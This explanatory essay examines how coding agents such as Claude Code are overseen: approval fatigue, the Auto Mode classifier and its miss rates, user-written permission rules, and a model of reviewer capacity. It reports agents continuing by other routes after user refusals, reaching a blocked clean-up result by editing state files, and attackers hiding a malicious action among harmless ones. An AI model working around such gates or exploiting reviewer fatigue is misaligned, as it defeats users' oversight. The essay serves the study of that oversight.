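Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, initially asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

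Users can reduce the number of approval requests by allowing a class of commands in advance. The rule `Bash(python:*)` names only one programming language but permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or contact a server. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, and many of those rules were this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

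Confinement usually means a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can use. Sandboxes can also bring back constant approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sandboxes that blocked test suites and software builds. The agent's software then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to switch the sandbox off.

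### What people do when an agent asks

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files or having flaws that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these, fewer than mistakes by the model (168) or weaknesses in the software around it (218). In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures and omit cases where a user read a request and stopped something harmful.

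The 31 uninformative requests are a separate problem from fatigue. Even a rested, careful developer would learn little from a request to run `python3 setup.py`, because the command doesn't show what the script does.

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The figure alone doesn't establish this, because most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most requests too. An experiment Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

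About 17 percent of testers refused the command when it came early in a session, and about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since most testers missed the command even near the start. None of their own files were at stake, so they may have been less careful than on their own computers.

Developers describe themselves as more attentive. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate.

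How closely people check a request also depends on what the agent asks to do. In the survey, 77 percent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Sixty-two percent would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 56 percent would never give it root access, which means unrestricted control of the computer. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access. A system that asked for approval only for the actions people worry about would at least be asking when they are most likely to check carefully.

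It can also be unclear what a refusal covers. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and continued the job another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method complied with the refusals. A user who won't let an agent read a password file may be ruling out only that file, or any approach that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between the two.

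### How Auto Mode decides

Auto Mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, replaces most of these requests with a model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. Actions the user has narrowly allowed in advance also run, but Auto Mode suspends broad rules such as the one for Python.
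2. Edits to files in the project folder run immediately too, because developers can usually review and reverse them with version control, which stores earlier versions.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first pass objects, a second pass reasons through the case before deciding.
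4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Auto Mode hands over to a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. If such a classifier reviewed the purchasing assistant, it would not receive the false note retrieved from memory, but it would still receive an employee's request for the payment, so it might well allow the payment.

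How many dangerous actions Auto Mode misses depends heavily on the test.

| Test | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic, at launch | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| AmPermBench, April 2026 | Actions beyond what a deliberately ambiguous request authorised | 81.0% |
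| Study with 1,053 testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements to the classifier | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7% |

At launch, the classifier also blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The 17 percent miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by the user's consent. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the change's history.

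*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts that make the user's goal clear but leave the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. Claude Code responded with 253 state-changing actions, 37 percent of which never reached the permission classifier because they were edits to project files. For instance, when the usual clean-up command was missing, agents got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Anderson's second requirement, that the system invoke the checker every time, was meant to prevent this gap.

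Even on the 160 actions it did see, the classifier missed 70 percent of those that exceeded the user's authorisation and blocked 32 percent of those that didn't. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent to a different workload and don't regard the results as contradictory. Ambiguous requests also make the right answer harder to establish, since someone has to decide what the user would have accepted.

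Anthropic changed the classifier after that test, partly in response to attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In August it made Auto Mode the default for individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan, starting with a later release.

Some of the evidence Anthropic published with the change is weaker than it looks. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions, and none succeeded with Auto Mode on. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest models with no permission checks, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with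 Auto Mode. However, users had chosen their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Independent researchers have to test Auto Mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released its source. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that Auto Mode allowed every call in the test that the user's own input told the agent to make. A gate that treats a user's instruction as permission can protect the user from actions the agent takes unasked, but it offers less protection from the user's own mistakes.

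### Rules that users write for themselves

People could set their own rules in advance instead of answering each request or trusting a model. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and similar errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. Yan calls the other seven overreach because they went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

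Participants used one of three systems:

- **Approval of each action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Model review.** Claude Sonnet 5 had decided beforehand to let eight actions run and to send ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **The participant's own rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

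| | Approval of each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants' own rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 32 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed 94 percent of necessary actions with approval of each action, 97 percent with model review, and a similarly high share with participants' own rules. The time these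 rules saved compared with approving each action was small enough to be due to chance.

The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. Even for private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked nothing the tasks needed.

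It isn't clear why they then approved so much. People who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests, so the people who did see them may already have been more permissive. But that can't explain the lower total, because it includes everything that "never" blocked. The three systems also differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan assigned the last group of recruits only to the rules system, though the result was similar for the first 94 participants.

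In the model-review group, the model flagged every case of overreach, but participants then approved 46 percent of them. A gate that refused these actions outright would have stopped all seven, but it would also have overruled people who wanted them, such as the 84 percent of the group who approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. It is harder to argue that other approvals reflected what participants wanted. Before the simulated day, participants in the rules group had said the assistant should never take certain actions. When it later asked them about 56 such actions, they approved 24.

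### When asking more often makes an agent less safe

If people pay less attention with every request, a gate can weaken its own reviewer by escalating too much. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a formula for the probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to *C*. After that, the probability of a catch falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 percent.

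Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and a reviewer can check 20. The 20 actions the gate ranks as riskiest include six of the dangerous ones, and the 40 riskiest include eight. The dangerous actions are evenly spaced among those the gate escalates.

| Actions escalated | Dangerous actions among them | Caught, on average | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
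| 20 | 6 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

With 40 requests, every fifth one is for a dangerous action, which makes eight. The reviewer is certain to catch the first four and catches the others with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the expected number caught is 7.0. Two more dangerous actions run without review. With 100 requests, the reviewer sees all ten dangerous actions but catches only one in five from the 60th request on.

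Escalating less is safer here only because the gate can identify risky actions. If it picked its 40 requests at random, the reviewer would see about four dangerous actions and catch 3.4 of them, fewer than the 4.8 they would catch by reviewing everything. In this model, a gate that can't identify dangerous actions should still escalate every action.

Turan's own calculation uses 125 coding-agent actions, many of them hard to classify, that a language model scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64 percent of the actions and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent for escalating everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72 percent and let 22 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 percent for escalating everything.

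These results come from a model, not from observations of people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and states that the main result follows from it. The tester study supports the assumption that attention falls as requests accumulate, but it contradicts the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Real reviewers may therefore provide much less protection than the model assumes, even before they tire.

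An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a gate that escalated 88 percent of routine actions let such an attack succeed 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a gate that escalated 26 percent of routine actions, the reviewer stayed within capacity until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

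### The case for more autonomy and the case for more control

The strongest evidence for letting agents run with fewer interruptions comes from the tester study, in which Auto Mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that Auto Mode allowed. Anthropic also reports that developers on its business plans who use Auto Mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Some of these developers may already have been more productive, so Auto Mode may not account for the whole difference.

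But the average reviewer is a low standard. Anthropic concedes that Auto Mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that Auto Mode missed and asks for more independent tests. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download files with a helper program. The command looks like routine setup, but the helper steals the user's data. He would rather run agents where they can't reach anything an attacker could use to cause harm.

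One argument for keeping people in control is that models lack some of the information they need. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that requests are imprecise and that some of the missing information, such as which documents a user considers confidential, isn't in the conversation, so even a better model couldn't infer it reliably. They add that planted text can mislead a reviewing model as well as the agent, though Auto Mode limits this risk by hiding tool results from its classifier.

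They also appeal to industry practice. Of the 21 commercial and open-source systems they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and by their count none used a model to check actions against the user's intent. Auto Mode, then already available as a preview, does roughly that and has since become a default. Wide use is weak evidence of safety in any case, and the same paper describes users turning into "OK-button machines".

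The argument from missing information is better, and Auto Mode's misreadings of consent support it. But it justifies asking people things only they know, rather than asking them to approve every command. If a user asks an agent to delete old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, the agent could ask whether to include branches shared with colleagues. Reviewing a plan lets people settle such questions before work starts. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans and only 3 percent of individual requests, though they probably reject many plans because they want a different design rather than because they have noticed a danger.

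The user can also approve or reject file changes after the agent finishes its work. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, since that can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and with fewer interruptions. Another 11 tasks had hidden destructive effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them, and YoloFS held the changes in the other three for the user to review.

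That review can suffer from inattention too. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that under a three-hour deadline he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. YoloFS can't hold back a payment or an email to a customer, so a gate still has to stop those actions before they run.

### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, on the same delayed timetable as the logging duty. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the context and how autonomously the system acts. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to:

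- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

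Most coding agents would probably fall outside these duties, unlike an agent that screens job applicants. A 97 percent approval rate for that agent's recommendations would not show whether the recruiters' oversight was effective. The employer could learn more by planting some clearly wrong rejections among the recommendations and counting how many the recruiters catch.
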